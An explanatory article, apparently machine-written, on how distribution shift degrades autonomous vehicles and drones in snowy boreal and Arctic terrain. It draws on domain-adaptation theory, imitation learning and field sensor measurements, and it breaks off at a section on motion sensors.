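# Why autonomous ground vehicles and drones degrade under distribution shift in Arctic, boreal and forest terrain

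## How an autonomous vehicle navigates, and what distribution shift means

An autonomous vehicle navigates with sensors and software, without a person steering it. It can be an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), which moves on wheels or tracks, or an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), also called a drone. Engineers build the software under one set of conditions. They train some parts on recorded examples, tune others by hand until the vehicle drives well, and often store a map from an earlier drive. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones the vehicle meets in use, such as snow that falls after the mapping drive or a forest where nobody collected training images.

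The term comes from statistics, where a distribution describes which values occur and how often. Photographs of a forest track, for instance, are largely green and brown in July and almost entirely white in January. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike anything well represented in the training data, such as the first snow-covered boulder for a network that learned from summer images. Researchers mostly use these terms for learned models, but the same mismatch can affect a hand-tuned controller or a stored map. It does not always cause a failure. For example, a wheel counter works the same whatever colour the ground is. Learning theory puts formal bounds on the error a shift can cause, but the example of a supply run through a northern forest is enough to show the mechanism.

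### Why armed forces want supply vehicles that drive themselves

In April 2026 the US Army asked industry for a UGV to carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. According to DefenseScoop (2026), officials wanted it to cross several kinds of terrain autonomously, navigate without GPS and keep a low signature, so that it is hard for an enemy to detect. *The Army wants an unmanned ground vehicle to evacuate wounded*, from Task & Purpose, explains that the vehicle is meant to reduce the risk to soldiers on the "last tactical mile" before the front line.

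Autonomous vehicles need to navigate without GPS because both natural conditions and hostile interference can disrupt it. GPS is one of several satellite positioning systems, known together as GNSS. In *One year in a forest*, a field report from Université Laval in Quebec, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) note that satellites sit low on the horizon in the subarctic, that snow-laden trees block the line of sight to them, and that ice on the receiver weakens the signal further. An earlier field report, *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (2021), found that dense vegetation made GNSS unsuitable for navigation on forest trails. Jacobs describes interference in *The Arctic's extreme cold is breaking even the world's most advanced military tech*, reporting that Norway's communications regulator recorded six GPS disruptions in Eastern Finnmark in 2019 and 122 in 2022.

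A remote driver cannot easily replace an autonomous system. The driver needs a steady video link, but trees that block signals from navigation satellites also block those from communication satellites, and mobile-phone coverage is thin. Delay on the link becomes more dangerous as speed rises, and the vehicle's transmissions can reveal its position.

### The ground, and how it differs from a road

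Many conditions stay steady on a maintained road. Ploughs keep snow from piling up, street lamps light the scene, and buildings keep their shape all year, so an old map stays largely valid. Lane markings give the software a fixed pattern to look for. *Overview of machine learning (ML) based perception algorithms* (Narayanan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) observed that developers of self-driving cars used machine learning mainly for tasks such as lane detection and object tracking, whereas military vehicles also face rough terrain, bad weather, smoke and missing GPS. DARPA's *RACER*, which describes the American defence research agency's programme for fast off-road driving, draws the same contrast. It attributes the slower progress of military off-road autonomy to complex terrain and the speeds at which vehicles have to cross it.

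The Laval group divides off-road terrain into two types. Off-pavement ground has no engineered surface but has a visible way through, such as a gravel road, a forestry track or a firebreak. Off-trail ground has no path at all, so the vehicle must find a way through vegetation and around obstacles.

In boreal forest, the northern woodland that forms the largest land biome on Earth, both kinds of ground change with the seasons. *FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2026) describes one site, Forêt Montmorency, north of Quebec City. About 6 m of snow falls there each year. It can lie more than 1 m deep in the open, and the banks beside ploughed roads often exceed 3 m. The mean temperature on the days the team's robot drove ranged from −19 °C to 18 °C.

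Farther north there are no trees, so a vehicle can't use trunks as landmarks. Pomerleau (2022), in a survey of robotics in snow and ice, describes plains where the skyline holds most of the useful visual information, wind-cut snow ridges up to two metres high, and whiteouts in which ground and sky look the same. Frozen lakes and rivers serve as roads. Success in a snowy forest is therefore weak evidence about the Arctic proper, a limit the US Army has acknowledged in its own planning. Peck (2026), in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*, reported planned experiments at Camp Ripley, Minnesota. UA.News' *US Army to test cargo-delivery robots in winter conditions* adds that they are tentatively scheduled for March 2027, and that the Army expects Minnesota's winter to provide relevant data but not to replace testing in the Arctic itself.

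### The stages of the software on a summer track

Suppose the supply vehicle sets out along an unpaved forest track in July. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete current system that shows what happens inside such a vehicle. The truck is one-fifth scale, weighs 11 to 13 kg, drives itself off-road at 6 to 10 metres per second and does all its computing on board.

**Sensing.** Wheel counters and an inertial unit, which registers acceleration and rotation, measure the vehicle's own motion (proprioceptive sensing). Cameras and lidar measure its surroundings (exteroceptive sensing). A camera records appearance, while a lidar times reflected laser pulses to produce a cloud of 3D points. Sensing involves little learning, but it depends on calibration.

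**Recognising terrain and obstacles.** A neural network trained on many images usually does the visual part, labelling regions of each picture as, for example, track, grass or trunk. AlphaTruck runs an off-the-shelf network 24 times a second and uses measured depth to place the labels on an overhead map. It also runs a conventional program that builds a map of ground height from the lidar points using only geometry.

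**Localization.** The vehicle must determine its position on that map. Odometry adds up measured motion, and its small errors accumulate into drift. To remove drift, the software compares current sensor data with a stored map. A common hand-designed method, iterative closest point, pairs each new lidar point with the nearest point in the map, computes the shift and rotation that best align the pairs, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It works as long as most of the surfaces in the map are still there. Where no map exists, simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) builds one during the drive and corrects it when the vehicle recognises a place it has already visited (loop closure). A supply vehicle that repeats one route can use a simpler method called teach and repeat, in which a person drives the route once and the vehicle later follows the recorded path alone.

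To judge **traversability**, the software estimates whether this particular vehicle can cross each patch of ground, and at what cost or risk. Engineers have long written rules by hand that penalize steep or rough ground. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known weakness of such rules, which is that tall grass has the shape of an obstacle even though a vehicle can push through it. The system in *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) needed no additional training, but in the hardest simulated environment it could not tell high grass from trees or rocks. Costs can instead be learned from expert driving. Triest and colleagues train a network on 50 m stretches of it, adjusting the network until the lowest-cost path on its cost map resembles the one the expert drove. The network's costs for anything the expert never encountered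 are guesses.

**Planning.** The planner compares possible paths. In TravSUITE each candidate receives a score of the form

cost of path = Σ C(x) + K₁ · N + K₂ · d

where C(x) is the traversability cost at each point x on the path, N counts the points at which the vehicle would exceed the local speed limit, and d is the distance left between the end of the path and the goal. K₁ is enormous, which rules out speeding, and K₂ sets how much risk a shorter distance to the goal is worth. The formula is hand-designed even where a network supplies C(x) and the speed limits.

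In each planning cycle, AlphaTruck's planner simulates 600 sequences of steering and throttle commands. Each sequence reaches two seconds ahead in steps of 0.02 seconds, for a total of 60,000 predicted steps. The planner runs up to 50 cycles a second.

**Control.** Those predictions require a motion model, which says how the vehicle will respond to a command. Baril, Deschênes and colleagues (2023), in *DRIVE*, give one for skid-steered vehicles, which turn by driving one side faster than the other:

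forward speed = r(ω_L + ω_R)/2 − g_x

turning rate = r(ω_R − ω_L)/b − g_ω

Here, r is the wheel radius, ω_L and ω_R are the rates at which the left and right wheels turn, and b is the width of the vehicle. The first part of each equation comes from geometry. The terms g_x and g_ω represent slip, the difference between the vehicle's actual motion and the motion calculated from its wheel speeds. Slip depends on the ground, so engineers estimate it from test drives. AlphaTruck can use either a simple hand-derived motion model or a learned one, which takes longer to compute and slows the planner to 30 cycles a second.

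A drone follows much the same sequence, but it has to find unobstructed air instead of firm ground, and its controller has to deal with wind instead of wheel slip.

### The same track in winter

By January, the most obvious change is in the camera images. Snow, which is bright and has little texture, has covered the brown strip that marked the track in July. A network that sorts pixels into a fixed list of classes will still assign a class to each one, even if none fits. Boxan and Lauzon's report attributes the vulnerability of deep-learning methods to how researchers sample their data. The network reflects the places and seasons they happened to record.

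The stored map is also out of date. Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation*, taught a robot a route at Montmorency in November, on bare ground, and tried to have it repeat the route in March on about a metre of snow. Ploughing had raised banks up to three metres high along the road. The lidar measured those banks clearly and accurately, but localization failed because the map contained nothing to match them with, not because of a fault in a learned model. The vehicle also rode about a metre higher than in November and at a different tilt, which changed every sensor's view.

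Traversability can improve or worsen as conditions change. The *FoMo* paper reports that an earlier robot drove over a frozen mud pit in winter and got stuck in it after the thaw. Deep snow can instead make ground harder to cross in winter, but a rule that penalises only slope and roughness will rate its smooth surface as easy, even where the vehicle would sink. The planner compounds such errors because it chooses the route rated easiest, and so favours any patch that the previous stage has wrongly rated as easy.

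The same throttle command now also produces different motion. Without slip, wheels of radius 0.3 m turning at 5 radians per second would move the vehicle at 1.5 m/s. If slip reduces that by 0.1 m/s on gravel and 0.6 m/s on snow (illustrative figures), the real speeds are 1.4 and 0.9 m/s. After a minute on snow, odometry based only on the wheels would record 90 m when the vehicle had covered 54 m. Baril and colleagues found that the slip values they fitted on gravel and on snow differed significantly, and that even their fitted model reached its limit on ice. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (Samson, Larrivée-Hardy and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that even a small difference between the ground at calibration and the ground in use can make a motion model inaccurate unless the software keeps updating it.

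Pomerleau describes a feedback loop that occurs in deep snow. A vehicle that tries to turn on the spot stalls. As the error grows, the controller commands more effort, and the spinning wheels or tracks dig the vehicle in deeper.

### Three causes of failure

These breakdowns can look alike from the outside, because the vehicle either leaves the track or stops. But they have three different causes, and each needs a different remedy.

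- **A learned model meets inputs unlike its training data**, as when a network trained on summer images labels a snow scene. New training images may help.
- **A hand-tuned algorithm or a stored map rests on assumptions that no longer hold.** More images would have done nothing for the lidar at Montmorency. The team got it working again by discarding all points below a set height, which left the trees to match against.
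- **Hardware fails in the cold.** Jacobs reports that American all-terrain vehicles built for the Arctic stopped after 30 minutes on an exercise in northern Canada, because their hydraulic fluid had solidified. Drones suffer most through their batteries. A sergeant in the US Army's 11th Airborne Division says in CBN's *Where Military Tech Meets 40 Below Zero* that about 45 minutes of battery life shrinks to a half, a third or a quarter of that in freezing weather. Norwegian and American troops also named power as a main difficulty at a NATO exercise in March 2026, according to Military Times' *After Ukraine, FPV drones could take on Arctic warfare* (2026). Retraining or retuning the navigation software will not thaw hydraulic fluid.

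Only the first two are distribution shift in the sense used here. A report that "the autonomy failed in the Arctic" may describe any of the three, so it is little evidence about machine learning until someone has established which one occurred.

That can be hard to establish. Rana and colleagues found in repeated testing that failures often came from interactions among algorithms, hardware, timing and surroundings. For instance, cold can disturb an inertial unit without breaking it, so that the software receives a plausible but wrong measurement. At Montmorency in March, the robot's battery ran out. Cold reduces battery capacity, but the team also found that the tracks it had fitted for snow used about twice as much power as wheels. The shutdown corrupted the logs of the lidar runs, and the team lost the detailed record of how well the lidar had localized.

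## What theory says about models used outside their training conditions

### Expected error and the types of shift

A model's error rate depends on the conditions in which it is used. Let P be the distribution of inputs and correct answers from which engineers drew the training data, and Q the distribution that the vehicle meets in use. For a classifier that labels each patch of ground as safe or unsafe to drive on, the expected error under P is the probability that it mislabels a patch drawn at random from P, and the expected error under Q is the same probability for a patch drawn from Q. Engineers usually estimate the error under P by testing the model on recorded images that they held back from training. But how well the vehicle copes in winter depends on its error under Q.

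The two can differ widely even though nobody has touched the model. Take an invented classifier that mislabels 2% of bare-ground patches and 30% of snow patches. If snow makes up 1% of the test set, the expected error is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28%

If snow makes up 80% of the ground in use, it is

0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 30% = 24.4%

The test score of 2.28% was correct, but it was an average over a mixture in which snow hardly counted.

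*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) classifies shifts by which part of the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. In a **covariate shift**, the inputs change, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The paper's example is a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The invented classifier also undergoes a covariate shift, provided that snow of a given appearance is as likely to be safe in use as it was in the test set.

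In a **label shift**, some classes become more or less frequent, but the members of each class look the same as before. A pedestrian detector faces this shift when it is moved to a country with more pedestrians. An obstacle detector would face it after a storm, when fallen trunks look the same but lie across the track far more often.

**Concept shift** means that the same input now calls for a different answer. A smooth white surface may have been a frozen road in every training image but may hide a ditch in the next valley. Such shifts can arise when something important that the model cannot observe changes, so the type of shift depends on the sensors as well as the terrain. For example, a motion model that receives only wheel speeds undergoes a concept shift on snow, because the same wheel speeds produce less movement. If engineers add surface type as an input, the same change becomes a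 covariate shift.

Unlabelled winter images can show that the inputs have changed, but not that there is a ditch under the snow, because they do not record what the snow covers.

### Importance weighting

Under a pure covariate shift, engineers can estimate the winter error from the old test set by counting each example according to how common it is in the new conditions. The weight of an input x is

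w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

Suppose the test set has 10,000 patches. The classifier mislabels 198 of the 9,900 bare patches and 30 of the 100 snow patches. Bare patches get a weight of 0.20/0.99, or about 0.2, and snow patches get a weight of 0.80/0.01, or 80. The weighted errors add up to about 40 + 2,400 = 2,440. Dividing by 10,000 gives 24.4%, which is the correct winter error rate, calculated without any new labels.

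The estimate is fragile because almost all of it depends on 100 patches. If the classifier had mislabeled 25 of them instead of 30, the estimate would have been 20.4%. The calculation is also easier here than in practice, where an input is a whole image and nobody knows the true ratio of Q to P.

The method fails if the test set contains no snow. P(x) is then zero for every snow patch, so the weight is undefined, and reweighting summer images cannot show how the classifier behaves on snow. The method needs overlap, meaning that every input possible under Q must also be possible under P. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, discuss a guarantee with an explicit term for missing overlap. The term is the share of Q that lies outside P, multiplied by the worst error that any classifier under consideration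 could make there. If 80% of the ground in use is snow and the training data had none, the term can reach 80 percentage points, and the guarantee then places almost no limit on the error.

### A bound on the error in new conditions

The best-known general result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers classifiers that choose between two labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every classifier h in a family H:

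ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½D + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The left side is the error in use, and ε_P(h) is the error under training conditions.

D measures how far apart P and Q are, based on disagreements between classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of the images sampled from P and some fraction of those sampled from Q. Half of D is the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair of classifiers. Calculating D requires no labels. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell the two sets of examples apart, since the better it succeeds, the further apart they are.

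The square-root term accounts for the finite sample of m unlabelled examples from each side. The VC dimension of the family, v, is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Flexible families have a high v and need more data.

The term λ is the lowest sum of errors under P and Q that any single classifier in H achieves. It is large when no classifier in H does well under both. Concept shift raises λ because when the same white surface has different correct labels under P and Q, a classifier that gives it the same label under both must be wrong under one of them.

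The proof compares h with the ideal classifier, the one that achieves λ. The error of h under Q is at most the ideal classifier's error under Q plus the rate at which the two disagree under Q. That rate is at most their disagreement rate under P plus half the distance. Their disagreement rate under P is at most the sum of their errors under P.

### Why the bound cannot certify a vehicle

The bound is very loose for the invented classifier. Suppose H contains two classifiers that agree on all bare ground and disagree on all snow. They disagree on 1% of patches under P and on 80% under Q, so half the distance is at least 79 percentage points. The bound on the error is then at least 81.28%, even without the sampling term and λ. The actual error is 24.4%, and tossing a coin would give 50%.

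Estimating the bound from a limited sample loosens it further. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with a linear classifier that labelled product reviews as positive or negative. Its VC dimension was 1,601, and they had at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. With 5,000 reviews and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is nearly 10, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews of each type of product, and neural networks for images are far more flexible than that classifier. Ben-David and colleagues stated that they had too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

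The unknown λ is a harder obstacle because estimating it requires labelled examples from the new conditions. A team with enough labelled winter images to estimate λ could instead measure its model's error on them directly.

Breitholtz and Johansson checked whether later work had solved these problems. They listed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed the value of its full bound. They then computed four bounds for neural networks on two image tasks, handwritten digits and chest X-rays, using data arranged so that covariate shift and overlap both held. In their standard form, all four bounds were vacuous, meaning they allowed an error above 100%. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to set the starting point of the calculation. The tightest bound that needs no labels from the new conditions used a version of importance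 weighting, but the researchers assumed they knew the weights exactly. The largest weight was about 11, compared with 80 in the snow example. This bound also applies to the average error of a collection of randomly varied networks, not to the single network a vehicle would use.

The theory is more useful for comparisons. In the review experiments, training on a more distant type of product led to higher error, as the bound predicts. The theory can also be used to estimate when old data stop helping. For a classifier of that complexity and a total divergence of 0.715, Ben-David and colleagues calculated that no amount of old data helps once about 3,130 labelled examples from the new conditions are available. The numbers would differ for a snow classifier, but a team planning winter data collection faces the same trade-off between old and new data.

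### Compounding error in learned driving

Changes in weather or place can cause distribution shift, but a vehicle that has learned to drive by copying a person can also cause it through its own errors. In imitation learning, engineers record what an expert saw and did, then train a model, called a policy, to predict the expert's action from the view. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem. But when the policy is driving, a small steering error changes what the camera sees next, and the vehicle may soon reach positions that the expert never occupied.

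Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty for an imitation-learned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Over T steps, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The square arises because one early mistake can affect every later step. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability of about ε. In the worst case, it never returns to familiar situations, and each of the remaining T − t steps carries a penalty of 1. Summing over t gives about εT²/2, which is within the limit.

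With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, independent mistakes would produce a total loss of 0.1, whereas compounding mistakes could produce a loss of 10 in the worst case. Over 200 steps, the figures are 0.2 and 40. The loss does grow quadratically in some problems, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, but not necessarily in every driving task.

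Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives, while the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it gets into.
3. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. They repeat the second and third steps, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

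The training set therefore comes to include situations caused by the policy's own mistakes. In the idealised analysis, the extra cost falls to about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the situations gathered over all the rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

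That condition is hard to meet in deep snow. If a single wrong turn leaves the vehicle dug in, even an expert cannot recover, so u is close to T and the quadratic growth returns. The guarantee also requires a policy that can imitate the expert well in all those situations, a suitable training loss, and a number of rounds that grows roughly with T.

In a racing game with a track that floats in space, a policy trained only on a person's laps did not improve with more laps, which were all much alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, Ross and colleagues had a policy that never fell off the track.

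The same gap in the data appeared in a real forest. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, trained a 420-gram drone to avoid trees using one cheap camera. Human pilots steer around trees early, so their recordings consisted mostly of straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller sometimes came closer to a tree than any pilot had, and needed a hard turn that was not in its training data. After training with DAgger, the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 km, at up to 1.5 m/s.

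Pilots who labelled without feeling the drone respond tended to command turns too sharply and too late. To help them, the team drew the pilots' commands on the video and let them label recordings replayed at a third of normal speed. Pilots also took over before crashes, so the worst situations were missing from the data.

DAgger collects training data only from the conditions in which it is run. Fifteen rounds in July would teach a policy to recover from the mistakes it makes in July, but would add no examples of snow to the training set.

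Later work has revised the quadratic result in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under plain behaviour cloning, with no expert on call, the policy's shortfall relative to the expert can grow in proportion to T rather than T squared. The proof requires a training loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a single policy used at every time step, and a family of policies that contains the expert's own. Under those conditions, methods such as DAgger bring no general advantage. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the shortfall. Foster and colleagues still expect that cloning's instability and DAgger's benefits are real in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain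 them.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic result for actions that can take any value in a range, such as steering angles. A policy can exactly match an expert's choice between left and right, but its steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. They constructed problems in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the physical system damps disturbances by itself. The result applies when the policy is smooth and essentially deterministic, and the learner does not know how the system responds to commands. The learner cannot tell from its data which of two possible systems it faces, and any policy it chooses to imitate the expert will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually produced less error than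 any learned policy.

Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in the simulation, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by a more elaborate random process. The exponential growth disappears if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over possible situations. This is consistent with the results from the forest drone, whose pilots flew too well to provide useful examples of difficult situations. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system does not damp disturbances by itself, demonstrations alone are not enough in the worst case, whatever the algorithm.

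### When a shift matters to the whole vehicle

A classifier's error rate counts every mistake equally, even though some mistakes harm a vehicle more than others. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge a shift by its effect on the whole system's decisions. On this view, a shift matters only if it changes what the vehicle does, and how much it matters depends on the consequences. In their example, a delivery drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species will probably fly on safely, but failing to detect a nearby tree can end the flight.

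Wrongly labelling a snow-covered ditch "safe" can lead to the loss of the supply vehicle, whereas wrongly labelling one of several open routes "unsafe" causes at most a detour. The overall figure of 24.4% does not distinguish between these errors. It can also understate the danger, since the planner favours patches wrongly marked as safe.

Errors also cluster in time. Engineers typically train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips, but a vehicle usually meets one kind of weather per trip. The invented classifier's 24.4% error rate is an average over a winter, and on a drive entirely over snow the rate is 30%. Suppose the vehicle gets into trouble only if it mislabels the same ditch in five consecutive frames. If the errors were independent, the probability would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But if the ditch looks the same in every frame, the classifier may repeat its mistake each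 time, which would bring the probability close to 30%.

The vehicle's own decisions can also widen or narrow the gap between training and operating conditions. A drone trained on data from slow, cautious flight creates a new shift when it flies aggressively, and it can avoid one by staying cautious where it has little data. It can also monitor itself and switch to a safer behaviour, but monitoring can miss errors because models often assign high confidence to wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The fallback must be safe in the drone's current surroundings, so a drone that lands because its vision is failing must not land on a busy road.

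Sinha and colleagues propose a research agenda and report no experiments, so their paper does not show how often such safeguards work. They consider it virtually impossible to prove that an autonomous system is safe without making restrictive assumptions, because nobody can list in advance everything in the surroundings that affects a learned component.

### The missing number

The invented classifier's winter error was calculated from an assumed 30% error on snow, but no theorem gives that figure for a real vehicle in a particular forest. Theory also cannot predict how often the resulting mistakes would change the route, or whether the vehicle could recover from them. Someone has to take the vehicle there, record the snow and establish which patches it can cross. Testing a hundred independent patches would measure an error rate near 30% only to within about 9 percentage points either way.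 Patches from a single drive are not independent, so a hundred of them would give a less certain estimate.

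## Measurements of sensors and vehicles in cold, snow and vegetation

Army engineers predicted many of winter's effects on robots before much field evidence existed. In *Cold Regions Issues for Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles*, Diemand and Lever (2004) collected what the US Army's cold-regions laboratory in New Hampshire knew about running machines below freezing and applied it to driverless vehicles. They drew mainly on experience with trucks and construction equipment. They wrote that vehicles begin to have problems at 0 °C and that problems with lubricants, batteries and materials can be serious below −20 °C.

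Many of these predictions can be checked against later measurements. The fullest set comes from Université Laval, which operated a half-tonne robot at Forêt Montmorency for 35 days over a year. The air temperature there ranged from −34 °C to 25 °C during the year, and the robot's coldest working day reached −25 °C.

### Lidar in falling and settled snow

A snowflake in a lidar's beam produces an echo, which the software records as a point in otherwise empty air. Pomerleau cites a case in which flakes triggered readings up to 20 m from the sensor. A flake near the sensor can also block the pulse (occlusion), so a tree trunk behind it returns a weak echo or none.

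Over longer distances, many flakes together scatter and absorb the light on its way out and back. The power that returns from a target at distance R is roughly proportional to

ρ · e^(−2αR) / R²

where ρ is the target's reflectivity and α is the rate at which the air removes light, per metre. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which a beam fades to 5% of its strength, which makes α about 3 divided by the visibility. As an illustration, if snow cuts visibility to 300 m, α is 0.01 per metre. The echo from a trunk 50 m away then has e^(−1), or 37%, of its strength in clear air.

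Courcelle, Baril and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Quantifying Visibility for Autonomous Vehicles under Extreme Precipitation*, devised a measure of visibility that a vehicle can calculate from its lidar while driving. They compared it with the accuracy of iterative closest point matching on recordings of Canadian winter roads. The matching was surprisingly robust to ordinary snowfall, but sudden gusts of snow could make it much less accurate. One plausible reason is that scattered flakes form no consistent shape, while a gust can look like a surface missing from the map. Diemand and Lever had earlier warned that winds above 10 m/s can lift settled snow into a layer as high as a vehicle.

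In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) counted the airborne snow points in lidar scans from two collections of winter road recordings, using a filter that picks out isolated, faint points. In the collection from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, snow made up between 0.7% and 28% of the points in a scan, averaging 9%. In the Canadian collection, the average was 6.7%.

Yang and Bos then tested five neural networks that detect cars. For the Michigan scans, the networks had been trained only on clear weather, and filtering out the snow raised their average precision (a score that rewards finding cars without false detections) by 6.72% on average. On the Canadian scans, filtering made almost no improvement. They attribute the difference to Michigan's heavier snow and higher-resolution lidar. But they had also retrained the networks on half of the Canadian recordings, so adaptation to the location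 and the sensor may explain part of the difference.

In both collections, detection improved as the amount of airborne snow increased. Cars in the snowier scans had more lidar points on them, and the number of points on a car was the strongest predictor of whether a network detected it. Yang and Bos suggest that settled snow makes a car bulkier and gives it a rough surface that scatters some light back to the sensor, whereas shiny paint deflects slanting pulses away. They cite their own controlled comparison of clean and snow-covered vehicles in support. They have tested only cars so far, not smaller objects such as pedestrians.

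Settled snow also changes the shape of the ground. In a two-week rover trial in a Canadian winter, *Lunar Rover Cargo Transport* (2026) found that lidar localization remained robust after 10 cm of snow fell. At Montmorency, much deeper snow stopped the scans from matching the November map, so snow depth relative to the landmarks probably matters more than the presence of snow.

### Cameras between bright snow and dark trees

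A camera can record only a limited range of brightness in one image, and its automatic exposure sets a single shutter time for the whole frame, usually from the average brightness. If snow reflects 80% of the light and spruce needles reflect 5%, and the needles are in shade that receives a tenth as much light as the snow, then the snow is 160 times as bright as the needles. In an image where pixel values from 0 to 255 are proportional to brightness, an exposure that puts the snow at 240 puts the needles at 1.5, which is practically black. A longer exposure brings out the trees but pushes the snow past 255, so it becomes uniformly white.

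Pomerleau describes this failure on sunny days and adds that automatic white balance shifts snow images towards blue. At high latitudes, the sun can also travel along the horizon for hours, casting long shadows that move quickly and change how a place looks. Smooth snow has little texture even in a well-exposed image, which leaves few features near the vehicle for visual localization.

Cold can disable a camera's exposure control. On the −25 °C day at Montmorency, the robot's rear camera continuously produced overexposed images. Boxan and colleagues describe this as the only sensor failure that extreme temperature caused during the campaign. Someone who saw only the images could have blamed bright snow, but the camera needed protection from the cold rather than a better exposure algorithm.

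### Radar on a pitching vehicle

Radar uses much longer waves than lidar, so falling snow disturbs it less. Pomerleau notes that wet snow stuck to the sensor's cover can still block it. The radar at Montmorency was also sensitive to the vehicle's tilt, because it scanned a single plane around the vehicle. On level ground, this plane meets tree trunks and banks. When the vehicle tips forward, the front of the plane hits the ground, causing echoes known as ground strikes, and the back points at the sky.

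A small tilt is enough to point the radar beam at nearby ground. If the radar sits at height h and the vehicle pitches down by an angle θ, the centre of the beam meets flat ground at a distance of h / tan θ. For a radar 1.5 m up, that distance is 17 m at a pitch of 5° and 8.5 m at 10°.

At one creek crossing at Montmorency, the robot pitched down suddenly, so its radar hit the ground on one side and got no returns on the other. The software then had too few points to match successive scans, and its position estimate failed. Most of the failures that Boxan and colleagues recorded for this radar odometry method happened at that crossing. The same problem occurs whenever a vehicle climbs over a snowbank from a ploughed road. The vehicle's angle was the clearer cause of the failures at Montmorency, but variable reflections from patchy wet and frozen ground may also cause radar errors, as Diemand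 and Lever had expected.

### Satellite positioning under trees and at high latitude

Satellite signals are faint when they reach the ground, and foliage, trunks and snow-laden branches weaken or scatter them further. To achieve centimetre accuracy, a receiver must work out the exact number of radio wavelengths between itself and each satellite, with help from a base station at a known position. Engineers call the result "fixed" when the software settles on whole numbers and "float" when it cannot. A float position is less accurate than a fixed one.

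The Montmorency robot carried both single-band receivers, which use one frequency, and multi-band receivers, which use several. On the densest route, where bushes grew up to 2 m high in summer, Boxan and colleagues obtained fixed positions 56% of the time with single-band receivers and 75% with multi-band. On the other routes, the figures were 68% and 95%. The multi-band receivers on average picked up more than twice as many satellites.

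These rates come from favourable conditions. The team chose mostly wide roads with a good view of the sky and placed a base station within 1.5 km of the farthest point. It also calculated the positions after the drive, when the software could use later signals to resolve uncertainty about earlier positions. A supply vehicle has to navigate with the signals it has received so far, and may have no base station. These differences help reconcile the rates with *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests*, which judged GNSS unsuitable for navigation on forest trails.

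Satellite positioning software can also overstate its accuracy. In the FoMo dataset, Boxan and colleagues observed that the processing software indicated millimetre accuracy when the true errors were centimetres in the open and tens of centimetres under the canopy. A navigation program that relies on the reported figure will give a bad satellite position too much weight relative to its other sensors.

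High latitudes make GPS reception under trees harder still, because the satellites stay lower in the sky and their signals pass through more canopy. GPS orbits are tilted by 55° to the equator, so at the North Pole no satellite climbs higher than about 45° above the horizon. A signal arriving at an elevation angle e travels H / sin e through a canopy of height H. Under trees 15 m tall, that distance is 15 m for a satellite directly overhead, 30 m for one at 30°, and 58 m for one at 15°. Montmorency lies at about 47° north, where satellites do pass overhead, so the fix rates measured there reflect the effect of trees but not the full effect of high latitude.

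The aurora disturbs satellite signals in the upper atmosphere. Charged particles from space create uneven patches of electrons there, and a signal that crosses them fluctuates in strength and timing. If the fluctuations are fast enough, the receiver loses track of the satellite. A multi-band receiver can correct for the average delay because the delay depends on frequency, but it cannot recover a lost signal. The Montmorency results do not separate this effect from the others.

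Ice on an antenna weakens the signal, and Pomerleau adds that a thick layer can break communication antennas. Icing also endangers a drone's propellers. At Montmorency, the team regularly had to clear snow off the base station's antenna. A base antenna standing on snow may also sink or shift, which moves the reference point for every position calculated from it.

### Motion sensors and compasses

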